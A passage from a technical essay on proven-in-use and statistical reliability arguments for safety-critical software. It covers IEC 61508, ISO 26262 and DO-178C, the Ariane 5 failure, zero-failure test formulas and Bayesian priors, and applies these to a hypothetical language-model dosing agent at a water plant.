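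An example from Ladkin and Littlewood shows why the new application must have the same operating conditions as the old one. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a specific combination of inputs switches on and in which the software no longer performs its normal function. The operating record leaves out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the record. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the distribution of inputs must be identical, not just similar.

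"Identical" is stricter than the arithmetic requires, but not by much. Suppose a record supports a PFD of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band. The new plant has the same operational profile, except that one demand in 1,000 is of a kind the software has never met. In the worst case the software fails on all of those, and the PFD becomes

0.999 × 0.0005 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0015,

which is only SIL 2. A difference in one demand out of 1,000 is therefore already too large for a SIL 3 claim, unless other evidence shows that the software can handle the new demands.

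Ladkin's example is a hypothetical temperature sensor. About 100 of them have run version 1.4 of the software for up to a year, accumulating more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. They normally work at around 100 °C. Occasionally something goes wrong and the temperature reaches 500 °C, so the operators shut the plant down, which restarts the sensor. In the new application, the sensor meets these extremes for a few hours every day, still within its specification. It also has new peripheral chips, which raise error signals more often in such conditions. Its memory buffer can hold the details of four simultaneous errors only twice between restarts. Nobody restarts the sensor now, so the buffer overflows the third time four errors occur together. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 would allow one dangerous failure in a little over ten years.

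The assessor in this story judged the two uses sufficiently similar because both were within the specification. But the old record contained few extreme conditions, and a restart followed each one, so half a million hours of operation provided almost no evidence about repeated extremes.

Engineers may also not know all the conditions that matter. Ladkin and Littlewood report an assessment in which the developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS satellite signals and assured the assessors that the software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A comparison of documented inputs would not have included the GPS signal.

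### Enough operation, every failure reported

The next section covers how many hours or demands a given SIL requires, but using such a figure first requires defining what counts as an hour. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* distinguishes calendar time from operating time and notes that some shipped units may be in storage as spares. It also raises the question of whether 1,000 items running for 1,000 hours are equivalent to one item running for a million.

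For some faults, operating hours added up across many units are not equivalent to the same number of continuous hours on one unit. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 1,193 hours of continuous operation. If 1,000 controllers each run for 1,000 hours before a restart, the supplier has logged a million hours and no controller has reached the overflow. A single controller that runs without interruption reaches it in the eighth week.

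Failure reports are harder to verify than operating hours. A software failure can disappear after a restart, a second channel can hide it from the operators, and users who put up with glitches do not report them. Suppose the software failed dangerously five times during the recorded period, and each failure independently had a one in ten chance of reaching the supplier. The chance that the supplier received no reports, leaving the software with a clean record, is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

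Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require perfect failure detection with no false alarms. Ladkin's sensor did not meet this requirement, because the part that broke was the logger, which could not be relied on to record its own failure. The 61508 Association accepts imperfect detection if the supplier can justify an estimate of the true fault rate, not just the reported rate. This is more practical, but the supplier needs a second source of information, such as inspections of returned units, to estimate how many failures went unreported.

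### When something has changed

IEC 61508-2 requires an impact analysis of any difference between the old and new operating environments. Analog Devices suggests looking at operating temperature, clock speed, power supply and the spread of input values. Changes to the software also need an impact analysis. Suppose the supplier of Ladkin's sensor corrects the overflow and releases version 1.5. The half million hours of past operation cannot be counted as evidence for the new version, because version 1.4 was, in Ladkin's phrase, "disproven in use", and nobody knows what other faults the new environment will trigger. The supplier can keep part of the case if the code that processes temperatures is separate from the code that writes the log. It can then show by analysis that the temperature code is correct and that the logging code cannot interfere with it, but most of the confidence then comes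 from the analysis.

### What the argument cannot replace, and how other sectors use it

A successful claim covers systematic faults. According to IEC's guidance for the first edition, reproduced on a help page from the automation equipment maker Omron (2025), the designer still has to meet the architectural constraints on hardware, calculate the rate of dangerous random hardware failures, and specify what the system does when it detects a fault. The claim extends only to the functions and interfaces that the evidence covers.

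In the process industry, IEC 61511 has a related concept called prior use. EEMUA's *Prior use* describes it as permission to use existing devices based on verifiable experience from very similar applications. The company that operates the plant usually has this experience, and it bears the responsibility. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) says that the user may hand the assessment to a supplier but remains answerable for the result. At a minimum, the user needs records of firmware revisions and a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe from dangerous failures.

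Separate rules apply to cars, in clause 14 of ISO 26262-8, and to aircraft, in the guidance on product service history in DO-178C, the main document on airborne software.

| Rules | How close past use must be | What the record can do |
|---|---|---|
| IEC TS 61508-3-1 | Same relative frequency of inputs, sequences and timing; identical hardware | Replace compliant development of existing software at SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
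| IEC 61511, prior use | Very similar applications | Replace the IEC 61508 techniques for avoiding systematic faults |
| ISO 26262-8, clause 14 | Identical product and conditions of use, or nearly so | Replace development work for a reused vehicle part |
| DO-178C | Relevant to the new aircraft and its use of the software | Meet particular objectives that the applicant agrees with the authority |
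| Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software | Demonstrably the same functions and input profiles | Count in the same way as factory or site tests |

According to Analog Devices, IEC uses the statistics to show that systematic faults are rare enough, while ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, uses them to show that the total rate of random and systematic failures is low, and accepts a lower statistical confidence. A car maker can therefore pass with less evidence about the software. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, so an applicant argues that the record is relevant and long enough and that problems were reported well, without converting hours of operation into a probability.

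The nuclear regulators are the strictest. They hold that operating experience alone cannot justify a safety system, and they do not accept it as evidence of good design. They also generally give no credit for experience from non-safety applications.

### A real-time operating system with 10⁸ logged hours

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common situation in which a client wants to run SIL 3 software on a real-time operating system, meaning one that responds within guaranteed times. The client has detailed logs of about 10⁸ hours of operation without a failure of the function in question, which is more than the client believes SIL 3 requires. Accumulating that many hours in a year would take about 11,400 copies running continuously.

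The calculation assumes that failures follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently and at a constant rate. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the only plausible single trial in that process is a complete run from start-up to shutdown. The input to that trial is everything the operating system received during the run, in order and with its timing. Almost every such sequence in the logs will have occurred only once, and the vast majority of possible sequences will never have occurred. To reuse the figure of 10⁸ hours, the client would have to show that the new application has the same distribution of sequences, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone would do so.

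They also say that exactly the recorded sequences would have to occur again, which seems too strict. The new runs only have to come from the same population as the old ones, just as a pollster can estimate a town's views from a sample of its residents. This is difficult to show, because the client can compare processor load, the number of programs running and the rate of interrupts, but the fault may depend on some feature that nobody compared.

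Trials also have to be independent. Ladkin and Littlewood cite the Linux kernel, which leaves part of its memory uninitialised at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator, so one run can influence the next. This is a smaller obstacle, since a seed is unlikely to cause many dangerous failures, but it shows that the client has to know how the operating system works internally before treating it as a black box.

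The 10⁸ hours in the client's logs could still support a case built on analysis and tests, but they cannot establish SIL 3 by themselves. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software allows operating experience with system software as statistical evidence that complements validation and verification.

### Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, ran software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4 for years. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The software converted a value that depended on this speed to a signed 16-bit integer, with no protection if the value was too large. When the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number such an integer can hold, the unit shut down. A backup unit running the same software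 had just failed in the same way. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket broke apart.

Most of the premises held. The software was largely unchanged, it had a real record of flights, and a failure in flight would have been hard to miss. But the operating conditions had changed. Developers had left the conversion unprotected because no Ariane 4 trajectory could produce a value that large. Another thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because the condition that triggered it could not occur on that rocket.

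According to the notes that Loebl circulated, the software performed exactly as specified. However, the specification did not include the new trajectory. The routine that failed also had no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, where engineers had kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The nuclear regulators' rules cover both points by requiring that the input ranges be demonstrably the same and that the applicant show that unused parts of the software have no effect on safety.

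### The case for accepting service history

Engineers continue to use the argument because the alternatives also carry risk. Rewriting an operating system or a mathematical library is expensive, and the new code will contain new faults. Widely used code has run in more situations than a test team could invent, and its users have already found many of its faults. Analog Devices adds that ten different teams have validated a component used in ten products. The 61508 Association recommends arguments from use "wherever possible", alongside the other evidence, when assessors apply its checklist at SIL 3.

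The weak point in the argument from maturity is that code matures through changes, and each correction produces a new version whose own record starts at zero. The checklist requires suppliers to show that fault density is declining. A decline is good evidence that the product is improving, but not that the current release is free of dangerous faults, since it also shows that earlier releases had faults and that customers were still finding them.

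Ladkin raises the most uncomfortable objection to strict rules. His sensor supplier eventually collects half a million failure-free hours with version 1.5 in the harsher environment. This is enough for SIL 1, but SIL 2 requires several times more, so the supplier honestly tells a SIL 2 customer to come back in two or three years. The customer goes to a competitor that has logged half as many hours but followed the development techniques in the standard. An assessor correctly approves the competitor's product.

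The problem is that a supplier who argues from past operation has to demonstrate a failure rate, while one who follows the prescribed process does not. Ladkin and Littlewood think developers should routinely demonstrate the reliability of safety software whichever route they take, but know of very few cases where anyone has. Relaxing the conditions on service history would also remove the imbalance, but only by accepting weak evidence from both suppliers.

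### A hosted language model

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software states that its positions still apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. The dosing agent at the water plant, for example, might use a language model that runs on the supplier's servers, and the supplier might cite billions of requests already served as evidence that the model is proven in use.

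The configuration consists of the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before each request), the tools the agent can call, and the hardware and software that run the model. The supplier controls the weights and may replace them. The plant cannot inspect them, so it has to trust the version label. Other customers use different prompts and tools, so the billions of requests are spread over thousands of configurations, hardly any of which match the plant's.

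The conditions of use do not match either. A model's record of summarising contracts or writing poems provides very little evidence of how it will handle chemical doses. Users also change what they ask for as they learn what a model can do, so even one customer's requests may differ from last year's.

Past operation counts as evidence only if it matches the model version and use being certified, however much operation the supplier can show in total. The plant's agent sends 10,000 commands a year, so if the supplier replaces the model every six months, there are at most 5,000 relevant commands for any version.

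Failure reporting is worse than for ordinary software. Users notice a crash, but a wrong dose can look as plausible as a right one. Most users never check the answers, and those who do may not report errors to the supplier. Nobody can confine the effects of retraining to part of the model, so an impact analysis cannot show that any of the old operating record still applies after the weights change. Editing one sentence of the system prompt raises the same problem, because it may affect the response to any request. The hosted model therefore fails on configuration, conditions, failure reporting and analysis of changes, so its volume of use cannot support a proven-in-use argument.

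### A frozen model in a narrow task

The plant could do much better by running its own copy of a model. It would store the weights in a file and verify the file's checksum at every start-up. The prompt, tools, processors and supporting software would stay fixed. Each request would start from an empty history and contain only a few numerical fields. This would satisfy the premise about configuration, and the plant would have no changes to analyse until it had to install a security update.

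Random sampling by a model would not rule out a proven-in-use argument. IEC notes that software can meet the conditions on the operating record without being deterministic, because hidden internal states may still affect its behaviour, and restricts its use for that reason. Ladkin suggests treating real software as a Markov process, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. A model that gives an unsafe answer in one run out of 1,000 has a failure rate that engineers can estimate like any other.

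The conditions are harder to satisfy. Water quality changes with the seasons, so the plant would need at least a full year of data and some reason to expect the next year to be similar. IEC suggests documenting the input combinations by dividing the input data mathematically into groups. That works for the simple dose rule but not for a neural network, since nobody knows in advance which inputs a network will treat alike. The plant could argue statistically that future requests come from the same population as past ones, but it could not document every combination as the technical specification requires.

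It would also need a way to recognise every dangerous command. If a fixed rule can do that, the plant should use it to block those commands and does not need to prove the model safe. The record is useful only where the danger becomes clear after the command has been carried out, for example when a laboratory measures the treated water. The measurements would have to be frequent enough to catch a brief overdose.

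The plant would have to collect the operating record before anyone could give the model credit for it. If engineers let the model only propose doses while the existing controller ran the pumps, the model would be responding to water conditions that the other controller had created. Once the model took over, its own doses would change the water and therefore the next readings, so small errors could lead to readings that never appeared during the trial. To obtain a record in the right conditions, the plant would have to let the model control the pumps, with protection in place that is sufficient without the model. That record would apply only to that model, at that plant, with those settings. It would still not earn the model a SIL under the 2010 edition, which Lundteigen interprets as excluding artificial intelligence from safety functions.

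## How much failure-free operation a claim needs

A supplier who meets every condition of a proven-in-use argument still has to show that the record is long enough. A table in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 lists how many failure-free demands or hours each SIL needs. The same numbers apply to tests before release, provided the test inputs follow the operational profile. The numbers come from a short formula that treats each demand as a random trial, like the toss of a biased coin. Engineers disagree about whether software fits that description.

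### Whether deterministic software can have a failure probability

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that statistical reliability usually does not apply to software, because software does not wear out. They would give a reliability engineer a figure of either 1 or 0 for the software, since the program is either right or wrong.

The case for a probability rests on the inputs. A deterministic program fails on a fixed set of inputs, and nobody knows when one of them will arrive next. Ladkin and Littlewood define the probability of failure on demand accordingly, as the chance that an input drawn from the operational profile is one of them:

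p = Σ P(d), summed over every input d on which the program fails.

If a program fails on only one combination of readings, and that combination makes up one demand in 2,000, then p is 0.0005.

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, represents each past demand as a ball in an urn, white for a success and black for a failure, so common inputs have many balls and rare ones have few. Someone who draws balls at random learns the share of black ones without knowing which inputs they represent. The formula therefore works for any operational profile, contrary to a reliability expert's claim that it required all inputs to be equally likely.

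The urn has to stay the same from one draw to the next. In statistical terms, the trials must form a Bernoulli process, in which each trial has two possible outcomes, the probability of failure is constant, and earlier trials do not affect later ones. Daniels and Tudor challenge the assumption of a constant probability. A program with a 16-bit counter may run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Some programs also have hidden modes, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97, which opens after a particular series of keystrokes. Daniels and Tudor also object to counting many short runs as one long one.

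Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. His example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It watches one input line and must issue a command if the line stays high for a set time. It then clears all its memory before anyone reactivates it. Each trial begins with the memory cleared, continues with the trigger and ends with or without a command, so no counter can carry over between trials. The leap-year fault violates a different condition, because the date is an input and every future date lies outside the observed profile. The 35,040 hours therefore justify no confidence about 29 February. A hidden mode does not invalidate the statistics if its trigger arrives at random, because p then includes the failures it causes.

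Ladkin is right that these examples break the model's rules rather than refute it. His answer on duration is weaker because he treats a million trials on one copy as equivalent to one trial on each of a million copies. That is true only if the software resets between trials, as the millisecond counter example showed. His answer on the leap year also requires someone to know that the date is an input, and developers sometimes overlook such dependencies.

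The Bernoulli model can sometimes apply even when software stores data. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program that stores recent temperatures and reacts if they rise too fast. They treat it as two programs, one that calculates the rise and one that responds to it. The second needs no memory, so its responses can form a Bernoulli process.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no stored state, and Ladkin agrees that nobody should take a number from Annex D without further work. The 2010 annex describes the approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems and compilers, which are among the hardest programs to fit to the model. In the mailing-list post *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Ladkin (2015) took this as a sign that the annex needed revision.

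The standards also differ on the use of failure probabilities for software. IEC 61508-3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software. According to the passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, the methods for predicting a failure rate from development data "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

### The formula for zero failures

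Suppose the conditions hold and each demand fails with probability p. The chance that n demands in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Let p be the highest failure probability that the claim allows. The tester wants software at this limit to have at most a small chance α of passing, so n must satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, gives

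n ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

The number of failure-free demands a tester needs is ln(1/α) divided by the claimed limit on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), where 1 − α is the confidence level. The logarithm is about 3 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. To support a PFD of 10⁻³, software therefore has to handle about 3,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%.

For a function that runs continuously, the chance of no failure in T hours at a rate of λ per hour is e^(−λT). The same steps give

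T = ln(1/α) / λ.

The p in the formula is a constant chance of failure at each demand. IEC's average PFD is slightly different. According to *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, it mainly describes how often hardware is unavailable and takes account of periodic tests and repair times.

Confidence of 95% means that software at the limit would fail such a test 19 times out of 20, and worse software would fail it more often. It does not mean a 95% probability that this particular program meets its target. Calculating that probability requires a further assumption, which Bayesian methods make explicit.

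The test also rejects a lot of software that meets the limit. A program whose failure probability is half the limit passes with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a program must have a failure probability of about 1/58 of the limit.

### Annex D's table

Annex D applies the formula to each SIL. The figures are the numbers of demands, or hours, without a failure.

| SIL | Demands, 99% confidence | Demands, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence |
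|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |

Daniels and Tudor's copy has 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. This cannot be right, because it is less than the figure for 95%, and higher confidence requires more evidence. The formula gives 4.6 × 10⁶ hours, as in the table above.

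The annex uses the strict edge of each band. SIL 2 covers PFDs from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², and the annex requires 3,000 demands, the number for 10⁻³. Showing only that software lies just inside the band takes 300. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables use this lenient edge, so they require a tenth of the evidence. The client with 10⁸ logged hours on a real-time operating system has more than three times the 3 × 10⁷ hours that SIL 3 requires at the lenient edge for 95% confidence, but only a third of the 3 × 10⁸ that Annex D requires.

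Analog Devices offers a possible reason for the strict edge. A component is usually one part of a safety function, and engineers may allow it a tenth of the function's failure budget. A designer who has calculated an exact target could argue for using it instead of either edge.

### Observation periods in the car industry

ISO 26262 asks for only 70% confidence when a car maker relies on past operation. The formula then has ln(1/0.3), about 1.2, in place of 3. This gives the following observation periods without a failure:

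- 1.2 × 10⁷ hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour
- 1.2 × 10⁸ hours for a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour
- 1.2 × 10⁹ hours for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour

At 95% confidence each period would be two and a half times as long. With the shorter period, a component exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing.

A large manufacturer can accumulate even the longest period. If a million cars contain the component and each runs for 400 hours a year, they accumulate 1.2 × 10⁹ hours in three years. A supplier with 100 sensors running day and night in chemical plants would need almost 1,400 years to accumulate the same number of hours.

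### What one failure does to the claim

The claim can still be supported after a single failure, but the test must be longer. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines this for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operating company had offered to show the regulator, separately from the licensing process, that the system's PFD was no worse than 10⁻³. It planned to run 5,000 realistic simulated demands with no failures. At 99% confidence, 4,603 failure-free demands would have been enough. With one failure, the test would need 6,636 demands in total.

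Littlewood and Wright also calculated the totals with a Bayesian method that treats every value of the PFD as equally likely before the test. This gives totals one demand lower than the classical ones.

| Failures observed | Total demands for a PFD of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |
| 5 | 13,104 |
| 9 | 18,778 |

A regulator will rarely accept a safety system with a known fault, even if the system could still meet its statistical target. The developer fixes the fault, and someone has to decide how long the next test should be. One proposal is to disregard the first test and start again from zero. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient. If the software failed on its first demand, a new test of 4,602 demands leaves out evidence that its quality is poor. A developer who keeps retesting will also eventually pass by luck.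 Software exactly at the limit has a 1% chance of passing each test, so in 100 attempts it has a 63% chance of passing at least once.

Their rule counts all the demands so far, so after a failure on the 1,000th demand the corrected software has to handle another 5,635 without failing, but after a failure on the 4,602nd it has to handle only 2,033 more. The rule assumes the correction adds no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a bad correction could make software worse by any amount, and see no way to rule this out except another long run without a failure.

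### The limits described in 1993

The usual target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. This is less excessive than it looks, because a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini shows that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The difficulty is proving, before the aircraft fly, that they will meet the target.

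In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

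Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment, removing six faults from a program cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Butler and Finelli later extended that trend to the aircraft target and estimated that developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that remain are harder to find and less worth finding. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

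Daniels and Tudor think the aviation industry's record since then rebuts this pessimism. By 2022 the industry had almost 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor, and more than 27,000 commercial jets were in service. They know of no passenger jet that was destroyed because such software failed to meet its requirements. If an average of 15,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year over that period, the total is about 1.4 × 10⁹ hours, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence. But this estimate pools many programs and versions, and it leaves out accidents in which the software did what an unsafe requirement specified. The record is also consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's prediction that nobody would know such a target had been met until after a great deal of operational use.

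In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though later writers often cite it for one. The 1993 paper mentions 10⁻⁴ as the lowest PFD that British nuclear guidance allows anyone to assume for safety-critical software. What a test can support depends on how many realistic demands it is practical to run. Faster computers have raised that number, and the doubt is now whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷, and the one proposed for a newer British design needed 10⁻⁹.

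### What prior belief can add

An assessor rarely knows nothing about a program except its test results. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor state beforehand how probable each failure rate is. This statement is the prior, and the test results then update it. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor whose prior favours no failure rate over any other. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the software survives another t hours is

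t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The assessor would have to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without failure to expect an even chance of it surviving another 10⁹.

A more favourable prior can shorten the test, but it then does most of the work. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that the target is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and that the developer can test for only 1,000. They describe the assessor's belief about the failure rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters a and b. The probability of surviving another t hours is then

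((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

With a prior of a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, the assessor reaches the target. But under that prior, the software already had a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failure before the test, and the test raised this to 50%.

The prior could come from the developer's track record. If n earlier projects with the same method all succeeded, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new program misses its target. This also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a way to measure that resemblance.

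Another approach, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for only a small part of the prior and assumes the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work that combines test results with evidence that a program has no faults at all. A simple version shows how this operates. Let θ be the assessor's probability that the program is perfect, and p₀ the highest acceptable PFD. The worst case is that an imperfect program has a PFD just above p₀, where testing is least likely to expose it. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the PFD exceeds p₀ is then at most

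(1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ].

For a p₀ of 10⁻³ and a remaining doubt of 5%, an assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 needs about 750 demands instead of 3,000. With θ = 0.5 the number is about 2,940, so the prior barely reduces the testing needed. With θ = 0.95 no test is necessary, because the assessor's doubt is already 5%.

The assessor's prior belief has to be that the software is perfect, or at least that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is well below the target. An assessor who starts out 90% sure only that the PFD meets the target may learn nothing from the test, because in the worst case the acceptable programs are exactly at the target and the others are just above it, and no number of successes can distinguish them.

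In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is mainly evidence of this kind. It is meant to prevent faults altogether, so it supports a probability of perfection more directly than a failure rate. They also complained that nobody collects the data needed to quantify this support, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. For the fixed dose rule at the water plant, a mathematical proof could still justify a high θ. A language-model guardrail has no comparable proof, and few people would give it even a small chance of never missing an unsafe command.

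### Testing the guardrail at the water plant

In the water-plant example, the guardrail may miss at most one unsafe command in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, it has to stop 3/10⁻⁵ = 300,000 independent unsafe commands without a miss, or about 460,000 for 99%. The agent produces ten unsafe commands a year, so waiting for 300,000 would take 30,000 years. If the guardrail misses one during the test, the total needed for 95% confidence rises to about 474,000.

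The plant does not have to wait for unsafe commands to occur in operation, because a computer can generate them and send them to the guardrail. At one a second, 300,000 take three and a half days. Systems with rare demands benefit most from this kind of testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and 1.14 million years for one that receives ten a second. They add that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone still has to decide whether each answer is right.

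Producing 300,000 commands is easy, but they must be independent and resemble the agent's real mistakes. Suppose the testers write 300 scenarios and have a program reword each one 1,000 times. If the guardrail gives the same verdict on every version of a scenario, they have run only 300 independent trials. These support only a claim that the miss rate is at most 3/300, or one in 100, which is 1,000 times the target.

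The real mistakes are hard to copy because the plant has only about 30 examples after three years. A type of mistake that makes up one in 100,000 of the agent's unsafe commands will almost certainly not be among them. If the generator leaves it out and the guardrail always misses it, that type alone uses up the entire allowance. A new version of the agent may make different mistakes, and the old test then provides little evidence about them, even if the guardrail has not changed.

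Weaker claims need far fewer commands. Supporting a claimed miss rate of one in 100 takes 300 commands, and one in ten takes 30. The plant could support the one-in-ten claim with real commands after three years, as long as the guardrail stops all of them, the agent stays the same and somebody would recognise any miss.

### Driverless cars and software updates

Driverless cars raise the same problem. Daniels and Tudor cite Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation on how many miles a driverless car would have to travel to demonstrate its reliability. The formula works for miles as well as for hours. If the rate for human drivers is rounded to one death per 100 million miles, a maker needs 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless car is no worse. If one death occurs during those miles, the requirement rises to 474 million.

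A car that is twice as safe as a human driver would have a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. So neither a single fatal crash nor 50 million miles without a death is good evidence of whether a car is safer or less safe than a human driver.

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 60,000 miles a year would need five years to drive 300 million miles. If the maker updates the software every month, the fleet drives only five million miles on each version. On their own, five million miles without a death support only a claim that the rate is below 60 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 60 times the human figure.

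Daniels and Tudor hold that any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. That justification should be easy for a correction to the seat heating, but it is much harder for a retrained network that recognises pedestrians. Yet treating every version as entirely new would discard information, since most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged.

The maker could count less serious events instead. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, a version would need only three million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse, so the five million miles a month would be enough. A claim about deaths would then depend on the ratio of deaths to injury crashes staying the same. It might not for a driverless car, which may avoid the minor collisions that people have and still fail in a rare situation at high speed.

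## Validation when the specification is incomplete

The zero-failure formula works only if engineers can tell a failure from a success, and for much software nobody has fully written down the difference. It is therefore important to distinguish checking that software matches its specification (verification) from checking that the finished system is safe in its intended use (validation).

Software can match its specification and still be unsafe. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. An interlock was meant to prevent the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. Its specification was to disable reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, because turning wheels normally mean that the aircraft is on the ground. The aircraft slid on a film of water on the runway, so its wheels did not turn. The software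 disabled reverse thrust as specified, and the aircraft overran the runway.

Jackson proposes stating the critical property in terms of the physical harm. For a radiotherapy machine, the property should be that no patient receives too high a dose, rather than that the beam stays below some intensity. At the water plant, it should concern the chemical concentration in the water leaving the plant. A guardrail that checks each command separately could allow two doses a minute apart that are each acceptable but together amount to an overdose.

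When a specification is complete, verification can supply most of the evidence that a system is safe, and validation mainly catches mistakes in the specification. A language model has no complete specification, so most of the evidence has to come from observing the system under realistic conditions.

### Validation in IEC 61508-3

Under IEC 61508-3, developers write a validation plan before they test. The plan lists the input signals with their sequences and values, the expected output signals, and other pass criteria, such as timing and memory use. Testing is the main method, although developers may add analysis and modelling. Developers must simulate normal operation, foreseeable disturbances and the conditions in which the safety function must act.

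In the 2010 tables, IEC highly recommends black-box tests at every SIL. It recommends process simulation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and SIL 4. It makes no recommendation on probabilistic testing at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. In probabilistic testing, test cases are chosen at random, each with the probability it would have in actual use. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) point out that only this kind of testing directly supports an estimate of reliability.

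Validation succeeds when a system meets its written safety requirements. The Warsaw interlock would therefore have passed validation against its wheel-speed requirement, unless a tester had thought to simulate a wet runway and asked whether the result was safe.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry encountered this problem with driver assistance. A radar may register the reflection from a metal plate in the road as an obstacle, so the car brakes hard with another car close behind. This happens because the radar cannot distinguish a flat plate from a tall object, even though no component has failed and the code has no bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards as "safety of the intended functionality". In its terms, the radar's limitation is a functional insufficiency and the metal plate is a triggering condition, meaning a feature of a scenario that sets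 off the hazardous behaviour.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a dry road, where tests show correct braking | Area 4: a situation nobody has considered, which the car would handle |
| Hazardous | Area 2: the metal plate, once somebody has found it | Area 3: a situation nobody has considered, in which the car would brake wrongly |

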